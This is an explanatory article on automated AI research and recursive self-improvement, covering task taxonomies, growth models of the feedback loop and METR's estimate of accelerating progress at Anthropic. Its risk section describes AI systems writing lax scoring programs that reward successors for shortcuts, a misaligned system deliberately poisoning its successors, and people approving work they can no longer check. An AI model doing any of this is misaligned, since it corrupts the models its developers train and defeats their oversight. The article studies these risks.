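# Automated AI research: its dangers, its value to developers and the proposals to limit it

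## What automated AI research is

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do a substantial part of AI research and development with little human direction. AI research and development means all the work of making better AI models, including choosing ideas, writing code, building datasets, running training and analysing results. Until about 2023, people did nearly all of that work. Since then, the companies that make the most capable models, among them OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (maker of Claude), have handed a growing share of it to the models.

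### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one that is among the most capable available at the time. It begins as a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers used to predict what comes next in a text. During pretraining, the developer feeds the network an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the next ones. A pretrained model writes fluently and draws on broad knowledge, but it is poor at following instructions or working through a long problem.

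Reinforcement learning supplies much of what is missing. The model makes many attempts at a task, such as a programming exercise, a checker scores them, and training makes whatever led to the good attempts more likely. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recalls that results in mid-2023 first gave his team confidence that it could scale up the training of "reasoning models", which form a chain of thought before they answer. This training works best where a computer can quickly check whether an attempt succeeded. Recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on it for that reason, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The paper's more than twenty authors include Pachocki and an Anthropic co-founder, Jack Clark.

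Developers evaluate, or test, the model throughout to find out whether it has improved at the things they care about, whether it misbehaves, and whether it has gained skills that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Chan and colleagues note that a full training run can take three months or more, so developers generally try ideas on a small scale first and use only the successful ones in the full run.

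### What AI researchers do all day

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, drew up a list of the tasks involved. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which takes its name from the database that economists use to break American jobs into tasks, has more than sixty entries in six phases:

- Decide: what to work on, which projects to continue, where to put people and computing power.
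- Design: research ideas and engineering specifications.
- Build: code and datasets.
- Run: watching training and evaluation runs and rescuing them when they go wrong, keeping large clusters of chips healthy, keeping the models that customers use online.
- Analyse: experiments, models, how a released model behaves in use, other people's work.
- Communicate: findings, feedback, status, decisions.

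Epoch's team considered sorting the tasks by stage of training instead. They decided against it because a task like writing code for an experiment occurs at every stage, and because real training is much messier than pretraining followed by a single second step.

OpenAI has since used the six phases to classify what its own researchers ask coding agents to do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the job as a sequence of steps: designing an improvement, writing tests to evaluate it, building the infrastructure to try it at scale, catching bugs and any unsafe behaviour that appears in training, and merging what worked into a core model. A failure at any step can hold up the rest.

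Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, argues that AI rarely advances through flashes of insight. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the network design behind current frontier models, arrive years apart. In between, people scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If so, a system that cannot come up with such ideas could still do most of the work. This is one company's view of its own field, and Anthropic acknowledges that choosing which problems to pursue, which people still do, may be the most important part. It also says it is unclear whether today's training methods can produce that kind of judgement.

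### From code completion to a successor

"Automation" can mean very different amounts of machine work. Epoch AI rates each of its tasks from 0 to 5. At 1, AI is an occasional convenience; at 2, it assists while a person leads; at 3, it does large chunks under close direction; at 4, it leads, finishing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises; and at 5, it works alone or nearly so. Epoch AI calls these ratings quite subjective, and they apply to single tasks. For larger pieces of work, a simpler test is who chose the goal and who worked out the method. The following four cases span the range.

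Code completion is the lowest level of automation. A programmer types, a tool suggests the rest of the line or function, and the programmer keeps or deletes the suggestion. The programmer has chosen both the goal and the method, and none of this is specific to AI research. Code completion is the simplest form of coding help, in which AI writes, fixes or explains software for a person who sets the task and uses the result.

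An agent that fixes a bug in a training run is well above that. An agent is a model that can act over many steps, running commands, reading the output and trying again. In an example from Anthropic's own operations, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude the problem, some text for context and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging flag that caused the crashes, then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix, all in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that the job would normally take two to three days. This is still coding help by the definition above, since a person set the task and used the result, but Claude worked out the method, and its fix allowed frontier training to continue.

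The next stage is an agent that runs a whole experiment toward a goal set by a person. In April 2026 Anthropic published a trial in which several Claude agents worked on an open question in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. They proposed the hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment and shared findings with one another. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, which is a large part of making a research question tractable, and Anthropic reports that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale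 models. Still, the agents covered nearly all of Epoch's phases other than "decide" within one project, so this is automated AI research in the proper sense.

The most fully automated form of AI research is a system that builds its successor. An Anthropic co-founder, quoted in TechRadar's *You would be able to say to it*, describes a person telling the system to "make a better version of yourself" and leaving it to do the work. Nobody has shown such a system. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist, tried a toy version for *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026). As an ordinary user, he asked a commercial AI to train as large a language model as it could from scratch. It did so from a single prompt, and when he asked for improvements, it tried a range of them with some success. The resulting model was far less capable than the AI that made it. Conitzer takes the exercise mostly as evidence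 that AI can carry out many of the necessary steps by itself. The exercise doesn't show whether AI could find the ideas that would make the next model better than the last, and an ordinary user has far less computing power than a developer could assign to the attempt.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen expected a rough progression in which AI systems first speed up programming, then take over parts of the research under human direction, and finally run complete research cycles. Epoch AI points out that future systems might instead make progress in ways that do not resemble human research at all, which a list of human tasks would miss.

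### Two meanings of "recursive self-improvement"

Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, means AI systems helping to build better AI systems, which then help to build even better ones. Full RSI is the extreme case, in which an AI system designs and builds its successor with no human involvement. An intelligence explosion is a period in which RSI makes AI progress accelerate sharply. In the version Chan and colleagues consider, years of advances happen in months or less. RSI could occur without an intelligence explosion if each round of improvement were small.

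People use the term "RSI" for both the partial and the full loop, which causes a lot of confusion. The software developer Simon Willison, on his weblog (2026), defines it as AI systems helping to train their successors. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applies it to AI that helps speed up AI research. Anthropic uses the term only for a system that can develop its own successor fully autonomously. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes some version of the loop as already operating, while Anthropic writes that RSI has not arrived. These statements are compatible because they refer to different versions of the loop.

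Even specialists have trouble defining recursive self-improvement (RSI), partly because "no human involvement" is a less clear boundary than it sounds. Conitzer describes a working group at an AI safety event that was asked to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with RSI. The members soon found that they had to agree on what the term meant. They were unsure whether it applied if people still did some of the steps, which already seemed to be the case, or if the AI did everything and people only supplied more hardware or approved its proposals. In that last arrangement, a person is formally involved but may be approving things they no longer understand.

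*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the loop can run through a whole research organisation, with AI agents, people, automated tests and data centres each doing a part. It disputes the picture, common in popular accounts, of a single program rewriting its own code. The paper counts a loop as sustained only if the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for making the next, which a rising share of AI work in the process is not enough to show. The repaired training run above meets that condition only if the resulting model was better at AI research than the one that did the repair.

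### From Good's essay to a company goal

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), by the British statistician I. J. Good, set out the argument before the technology existed. Many authors date the paper to 1965, the copyright year of the volume it appeared in. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

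The first steps of the argument follow from the definition, but the last also assumes that successive improvements don't become so much harder to find that the process stops. Later critics, including the AI researcher François Chollet, have disputed this assumption, citing diminishing returns and other limits on the loop. Good was both hopeful and worried. His essay opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

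For decades, mainly theorists and futurists discussed the idea. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made it central to his warnings about AI in the 2000s and 2010s, and by 2008 people debating it were calling the sudden take-off "foom". Most academic researchers avoided the subject. In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI set itself a target date for an automated "research intern", and it is now working towards a full automated researcher. Start-ups whose whole business is RSI followed; Conitzer lists Recursive, Ricursive Intelligence, Mirendil and Discovery Loop. The companies need only a machine that can do the work of an AI researcher, a lower requirement than Good's machine that beats people at everything.

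Some of this is salesmanship. *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026) quotes the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who thought Anthropic's account of its own productivity contained "some marketing" along with a lot of sincere belief. It also quotes a technology analyst who noticed how much early investment had gone to start-ups in this field. Conitzer shares the general suspicion of company claims but doubts that a firm would advertise how much damage its product could do.

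Some researchers inside the industry also dissent. Weston and Foerster (2025), both at Meta, call self-improvement "fraught with danger" in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*. They propose that developers build systems to do research with people, from the first idea to the experiment, which they think would be both safer and easier to achieve.

### A goal that its makers fear

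OpenAI writes in the same document that announces its progress towards an automated researcher that it does not yet know how to get safely to full RSI. Pachocki, who expects the current pace of progress to continue into RSI, calls for "extreme caution". Anthropic worries that the rare cases in which today's models depart from their makers' intentions could compound as models build their successors, until people lose control. Of the 25 researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues, 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviews were not a representative survey of the profession, since only 25 of the 182 people invited took part and the interviewers looked partly for people who had already written on the subject. The sample did include seven research scientists then working at frontier companies.

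Supporters cite the same capability as a reason to go ahead. Fortune (2026) reports that some people hope recursive self-improvement (RSI) would produce a breakthrough in alignment, the work of making AI systems follow human intentions and values. OpenAI similarly argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher.

The agents used for AI research are also used for other work, so there is no separate system to restrict. Anthropic sells Claude Code, the coding agent its own staff use, and OpenAI uses its public list prices to value its researchers' use of agents. An agent that can trace a crash in a training job can also trace one in a bank's payment system, and businesses pay for it to do so.

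## How AI that improves AI feeds back on itself, and how strong the effect is now

The loop begins when a developer trains a model that is better at research than its last one. Its staff use the model to write code, run experiments and analyse the results, so the company can try more ideas each month. Some of those ideas become better algorithms, which can produce a more capable model with the same chips or an equally capable one with fewer. The developer uses these algorithms in the next training run, and the resulting model is better still at research. It also needs less computing power at any given level of skill, so the same data centre can run more copies of it.

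Each pass also uses up some of the easier improvements, so the remaining ones are harder to find. Whether the loop speeds up or peters out depends on which of the two effects is larger, and a simple mathematical model from the economics of innovation makes the comparison exact.

### The returns ratio

Let A stand for software efficiency, the amount of capability a developer gets from a fixed stock of compute (processing power). If A doubles, the same chips do what twice as many did before. Let S stand for research effort, whether people or machines supply it. In the model,

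growth rate of A = θ · S^λ · A^(−β)

The constant θ (theta) sets the overall pace. λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work and wait for the same machines. With λ = 0.6, doubling the effort raises the pace by a factor of 2^0.6, or about 1.5. β (beta) measures how fast new improvements become harder to find. With β = 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the pace from a given effort to about 71% of what it was.

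As long as people do all the research, S grows only as fast as companies can hire. If hiring stopped, A would go on rising, but more and more slowly. Now suppose that AI systems supply all the effort and the number of chips stays fixed. A doubling of A lets the developer run twice as many AI researchers on those chips, so S rises in proportion to A. Put A in place of S and the formula becomes

growth rate of A = θ · A^(λ−β)

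The exponent is positive when λ is larger than β, which means the returns ratio ρ (rho) = λ/β is above 1. Each improvement then adds enough to the research effort to outweigh the added difficulty of the next one, so progress accelerates. When ρ is exactly 1, A grows at a steady exponential rate. When ρ is below 1, growth slows but never stops.

The table shows two examples with made-up values of λ and β. In both, the first doubling of A takes 12 months.

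| Doubling of A | Illustration 1: λ = 0.6, β = 0.5, ρ = 1.2 | Illustration 2: λ = 0.6, β = 0.75, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12.0 months | 12.0 months |
| 2nd | 11.2 months | 13.3 months |
| 3rd | 10.4 months | 14.8 months |
| 4th | 9.7 months | 16.4 months |
| 5th | 9.1 months | 18.2 months |
| 11th | 6.0 months | 33.9 months |

Each doubling takes about 93% as long as the one before (2^−0.1) in the first illustration, and about 11% longer (2^0.15) in the second. Ten doublings, a thousandfold gain in efficiency, take about seven and a half years in the first case and almost seventeen in the second. If the formula always held, efficiency in the first case would become infinite after about fifteen years. That is physically impossible, so the formula has to fail at some point before then, but we can't work out from it where.

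A ratio above 1 therefore does not by itself mean an intelligence explosion. With ρ = 1.2, the doubling time halves only after ten doublings. The starting speed matters as much. If the first doubling took three months instead of twelve, the same ten doublings would take under two years.

A measured speed-up is weak evidence about ρ, because progress can also speed up for a while when ρ is below 1. If a company's research effort suddenly rises to about 3.2 times its previous level, the growth rate doubles at λ = 0.6, whatever β is. With β = 0.75, the growth rate then falls as improvements get harder, unless something other than better software keeps adding effort.

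### Delays, losses and other developers

The formula assumes that a gain in efficiency becomes extra research at once and in full. Mikhail Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, drops both assumptions. He defines a reproduction number for AI research, much like the one for an infectious disease. If it is above 1, a small improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle, and if it is below 1, the improvement's effects die out. The number is χ·a/σ, where a is how strongly better AI could raise research productivity if nothing got in the way, χ (chi) is the fraction of that gain that survives the development process, and σ (sigma) is the rate at which further progress gets harder.

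If χ is 1 and there is no delay, a corresponds to λ, σ corresponds to β, and the reproduction number is ρ. Losses lower the reproduction number, so in the first illustration above, a developer that lost more than a sixth of the potential gain would fall below the threshold even though ρ is 1.2. Burtsev says gains can be lost when AI-written work fails its evaluation, cannot be run safely or never gets into the next model. Having people in the process does not necessarily lower χ, because a company whose staff quickly check and merge good AI work can have a higher χ than one whose very autonomous agents produce unusable output.

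The length of a development cycle limits how fast a self-amplifying loop can grow. However many chips and researchers a company adds, a gain can multiply by the reproduction number at most once per cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a six-month cycle, growth is at most 44% a year. Growth is slower still when the reproduction number is barely above 1, so at first the loop's effect is hard to tell from ordinary progress.

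Burtsev also shows that the self-amplifying phase can be temporary. As one approach to building AI nears its limits, σ climbs until the reproduction number falls back below 1, and the loop damps out unless somebody finds a new architecture or another large scientific advance. And companies learn from each other. Take two developers, each of which turns one unit of improvement into 0.7 of a further unit for itself and 0.4 for its rival. Neither could sustain the loop alone, but between them each unit yields 1.1. (The figures are again invented; the result that an industry can cross the threshold before any of its members does is Burtsev's.)

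Cunningham and colleagues (2026) independently derived a closely related condition for self-sustaining acceleration, as Burtsev acknowledges. Their condition uses elasticities (the percentage by which one quantity changes when another changes by one percent), and its threshold is also 1. The agreement between the two derivations is some reassurance about the form of the condition, but it does not show which side of the threshold the industry is on.

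### What holds the loop back

The growth model's largest simplification is the assumption that AI supplies all the research effort. In practice, AI does some tasks far faster than people and hardly helps with others. The tasks it doesn't speed up limit the overall gain, according to Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl formulated for parallel computing. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI makes 80 days of the work ten times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 8 and the other 20 stay the same, so the project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so the speed-up can't exceed 5 times.

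By the same arithmetic, the last tasks to be automated are the most valuable. If AI's share of the work rises from 80% to 95%, and AI still does its share ten times as fast, the overall speedup rises from 3.6 times to 6.9 times and its ceiling from 5 times to 20 times. OpenAI expects a similar pattern in its own research, with the least automatable tasks taking up a growing share of researchers' effort and becoming the important bottlenecks.

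Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of tasks, but researchers take on new ones when code becomes easy to produce. They write more of it, build tools they would not have bothered with, and run experiments that previously weren't worth the trouble. So the law can understate what a company gains when code becomes very easy to produce, even if it correctly predicts how long the original project would take.

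Compute for experiments is one candidate for the stubborn 20%. An AI system that thinks of an experiment in a minute still has to wait for chips to run it, and running copies of the system also takes up chips. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. In the growth model, a compute bottleneck means that S no longer rises in proportion to A. Better algorithms ease the constraint somewhat because they reduce the compute that many experiments need.

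Human judgement may be the other bottleneck. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide what to scale up, and very little of what the coding agents write is high-level planning. Other bottlenecks have eased, though. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026 because agents had become good at troubleshooting, and one team has stopped holding them.

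### An outside measurement at Anthropic

The best evidence on how strong the loop is now comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November, after eleven weeks of work inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to two and a half full-time staff and held about fifteen interviews. The team also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, headcount and the company's spending on agents. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

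METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Behind this stands a more precise measurement. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR estimates that since October 2025 the index for Anthropic's models has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In other words, the company made about two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year. (It doesn't mean that the models are twice as good.)

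The confidence interval covers only part of the uncertainty, because the estimate also depends on the choice of analysis. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices. When the team included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggests that the gap may exist because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do.

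The choice of index also matters. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, could not get a clear explanation of why Anthropic's index and Epoch's disagree. His best guess is that Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics drives the upper end of Epoch's. He would watch Anthropic's more closely because he thinks coding agents matter more for starting a feedback loop. That seems right to the extent that coding is the bottleneck, but it also means relying on an index that gives most weight to the kind of work at which AI has improved fastest.

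Part of the result comes from unreleased models, so an outsider with only the public models would have seen a weaker trend. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's technical document for Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7, and that METR got a higher figure because it had data on newer models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three of these by METR's codenames, Models 2, 3 and 4, and says their training finished between July and October.

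### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

A company can speed up for many reasons, such as more chips, more staff or a lucky discovery. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If that is right, progress from software must have sped up more than total progress did. Suppose, for illustration, that half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from growing compute and half from better software. If total progress doubled while compute contributed at the same rate as before, the rate of progress from software must have tripled.

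METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this substantially uncertain. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. These guesses give a rough research uplift, meaning how many times faster progress goes with AI assistance than without it. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old rate and AI supplies 80% of the increase, it would be moving at 1.2 times its old rate without AI. The uplift is then 2 divided by 1.2, or about 1.7. The true uplift is probably a bit higher, since AI already gave some help during the comparison period.

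Very little of the gain comes from AI working alone. Anthropic's researchers told METR that the gains came mainly from AI assistance. METR judges that the models cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training fully on their own, though researchers described "signs of life".

METR lists reasons why it could be wrong in either direction. The index concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, so it may overstate progress on other tasks. Anthropic's progress in 2023–2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. On the other hand, some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful the models became in practice. Models are also reaching the top scores on many of the benchmarks, which makes further gains harder to measure.

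Readers also have to trust METR's judgement to a degree that METR itself considers far from ideal. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. METR's independence is some reason to trust it, as is its disclosure that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

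Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes in full. He wrote that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and added that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the company's research.

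Anthropic's public figure was lower. Its August risk report described a large speed-up from AI that fell short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version, which METR also read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, an Associated Press story published by KSL. Anthropic was about to sell shares, so it might have been expected to overstate the speed-up instead.

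In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Why staff estimates run so much higher

Estimates from people who use the models are several times larger. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees with access to the most capable internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to the Indian Express. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and one person's gain does not carry over to the company as a whole.

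Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines what Anthropic's earlier claim of a fourfold gain, made in April, would mean if it were true. On a straightforward reading, the company would be just as well off if it lost all AI assistance and its technical employees instead did four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The essay considers that very unlikely, and a twelvefold gain would require far more. Someone who now finishes a script in five minutes instead of an hour has had a twelvefold gain on that script alone, and could easily report that figure in a one-line poll.

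Experiments give reason to distrust such impressions. METR (2026) ran trials in which open-source developers did some tasks with AI tools and some without. In early 2025, AI made the tasks take 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. In a later round, developers from the original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals include no effect. METR thinks the later tools probably did speed people up. The developers and tasks with the most to gain may have dropped out of the experiment, and the true effect on them could be much larger.

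People in the early study overestimated AI's effect on their time by an average of 40 percentage points (METR, 2026). Surveys tend to show bigger productivity gains than field experiments. METR still considers them useful because they are cheap and can reach people inside the large AI companies, where a randomised trial would be hard to arrange.

Counting output avoids relying on people's perception of their own productivity, but the counts can mislead if the output itself has changed. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), who works at METR, applied several standard economic models to this figure, and all of them imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. His calculation assumes that code today is as good and as concise as code from before 2025. If agents write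 longer code for the same job, the eightfold figure is too high to use in the models. Kwa labels the conclusion his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it.

Even if Kwa is right, doubling each researcher's output may not double the pace of progress, because the compute available for experiments does not double with it.

### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic also tracks automation directly, with an index that rates pieces of research and development by the model's level of autonomy, on a scale much like Epoch AI's. By the company's count, Claude, under human supervision, led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, which is a weakness, although a steady bias would distort the estimated level of automation more than the trend.

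By Amdahl's law, research would go only about 1.35 times faster if the index measured shares of working time and Claude did its 26% instantly while helping with nothing else. A doubling of speed would have to come largely from help with the other 74%, which fits what the researchers told METR.

Anthropic also tested Claude's research judgement by comparing the next step it would take with the one a person had actually taken. Claude's choice was better in 64% of cases at moments picked because the human choice was weak, and in about 20% where the human choice was strong. The 64% alone is little evidence of Claude's overall judgement, because weak choices are easier to beat. If, say, one human choice in ten were weak, Claude's choice would be better about a quarter of the time overall. That would still be useful in a tool for second opinions, but it is well short of what one would want from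 a system that sets the direction of research by itself.

OpenAI's data measure how much its research organisation uses agents. By mid-August, agents there were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday. Until June, they had run for fewer hours than people worked. The median researcher now uses more than $600 of agent time a day at the company's public prices, and the top tenth use more than $7,000.

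These figures measure running time, and an agent can run for eight hours without making progress. If a day of agent work were equal to a day of human work, OpenAI would have 4.1 times its human research effort, and under the growth model with λ = 0.6, progress would be about 2.3 times as fast. The evidence suggests that the two are not equal. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. That figure excludes failed tasks and those whose outcome OpenAI could not determine, using another AI system as the judge.

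OpenAI's researchers are also running more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. The increase coincides with heavier use of its coding agent, Codex. But the company's compute also grew a great deal over the same period, and OpenAI does not try to separate the two causes.

All of this evidence comes from inside the companies. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested research ability from outside. The team gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all of the engineering and wrote up their results, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both write-ups. When the team repeated one of the cases with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the outcome was similar.

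The sample is only two papers, and both models have since been overtaken. Still, the result is a useful contrast to Anthropic's trial on weak supervisors, where the agents could check their progress at every step against a scoring rubric. Here the agents had no such rubric and had to judge for themselves what would count as a worthwhile finding. AI research contains both kinds of work, and the speed of the feedback loop depends on how much of it people can turn into work that can be scored at each step.

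### Whether the loop sustains itself

Not everyone sees an acceleration in the data. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam used the companies' published results and read OpenAI's scores on real research tasks as flat. He wrote before METR's findings came out, and his view was fair given the public record. The commentator thezvi draws the opposite conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He grants that someone looking only at public models could describe the past year as a single jump at Claude Mythos, with an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, but he thinks the internal models rule out that description.

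METR's findings count against Naam's reading, at least for Anthropic. The evaluators had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because returns diminish and so much past progress depended on growing compute. thezvi points out that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

In Burtsev's analysis, however, rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient for a self-amplifying loop, one with a reproduction number above 1. More chips or a burst of human effort can speed up progress in a damped loop, and a self-amplifying loop can start too slowly for anyone to notice. To tell them apart, one would have to estimate, over several generations of models, how much each improvement added to later research and how much harder the next improvement became. Even a steep benchmark trend cannot provide these estimates. METR saw some figures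 of the kind needed, particularly on algorithmic progress, but could not publish them.

Forecasts that extend the current curves leave out this step. Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's automation data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Thezvi's naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement possibly less than a year away. The arithmetic is not outlandish, since the growth from under 1% to 26% took six months. But the early gains presumably came from the tasks that were easiest to hand over, and by Amdahl's law the remaining tasks largely determine how much faster research can get overall.

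METR is least sure about whether those remaining tasks will slow progress. It saw no evidence that algorithmic progress, training compute, compute for experiments or data would significantly hold Anthropic back over the next twelve months, and concludes that there is a significant risk of still faster acceleration. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it says it is not confident in its current assessment.

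## Why automated AI research is rated among the most dangerous capabilities

Forethought's interview study *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* notes that the safety frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind both flag a rapid, AI-driven rise in capabilities as potentially dangerous. Unlike strong biological skills, which could help somebody make a pathogen, or strong hacking skills, which could help somebody shut down a hospital, a model's skill at AI research directly produces only another model.

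Automated AI research is rated among the most dangerous capabilities mainly because it brings forward every other capability. If research goes twice as fast, the biological and hacking skills that models would have learned in four years arrive in two, along with whatever else they were going to learn. One of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed called it a "superset worry". But the danger depends on how harmful those capabilities are, so somebody who expects future models to be harmless has much less to fear from getting them early.

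One of the usual safeguards also doesn't apply to automated research. Developers guard against biological and cyber misuse partly by training models to refuse certain requests from customers, but requests for AI research usually come from the developer's own staff as part of their job.

### Progress outruns testing and law

Testing a model and fixing the problems found take time, and passing laws takes longer. Suppose legislators need two years to get from the first sign of a danger to a working rule, and the danger takes three years to develop at today's pace. The rule then arrives a year early. If AI progress doubles in speed and legislators still need two years, the danger develops in eighteen months and the rule arrives six months late.

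Estimates of the possible speed-up vary too widely to settle such a calculation. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports an estimate of 2 to 20 times, based on interviews with AI researchers. It also reports that the researcher Tom Davidson raised the possibility of a thousandfold leap in capabilities within a year.

The argument also holds only if defences speed up less than threats do, and this varies by field. Chan and colleagues think attack and defence could keep pace with each other in cybersecurity, because both are largely digital. Defence is harder in biology. AI could speed up the design of both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus then copies itself and spreads, while people still have to manufacture the vaccine, ship it and give it to each patient. Models could also become able to help with bioweapons before anyone has good safeguards against misuse.

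### Flaws that pass from one model to the next

An AI system that does AI research writes much of what shapes its successor, including training code, practice tasks and the programs that score attempts at those tasks. If the system tends to cut corners where no checker will notice, a scoring program it writes may miss the same shortcuts, and training would then reward the successor for taking them. The successor is more capable, so it finds subtler shortcuts, and it also writes the scoring programs used to train the model after it.

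The harm in this scenario is unintended, but Chan and colleagues also consider a deliberate version, in which a misaligned system "poisons" the development of its successors. In either case, a flaw found late is expensive to fix. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that removing a flaw from a trained model means retraining it, and that the flaw may be undetectable by then.

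The weakest step in the argument is the claim that flaws grow from one generation to the next. Each new model goes through fresh training and testing, which can remove flaws as well as pass them on. A fault that appears in one task in 10,000 would reach about one in ten after ten generations if it doubled each time. If testing then removed half of these faults in each generation, the rate would stay at one in 10,000. The faults most likely to survive are the ones the tests miss, which is worrying but doesn't establish how fast they would spread.

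Anthropic, too, warns only that failures could compound. In a passage quoted in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026), the company admits that it is least certain about whether and how the alignment problems will be solved. Goldstein, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks Anthropic understates the danger. But he also expects the development of new models to become "instantaneous", which is hard to reconcile with training runs that take three months or more.

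### People approve work they no longer understand

Researchers have long worried that AI would produce work too difficult for people to check. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of work will become too great to check much sooner. They quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who barely looks at raw code any more, and an Anthropic employee who describes days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

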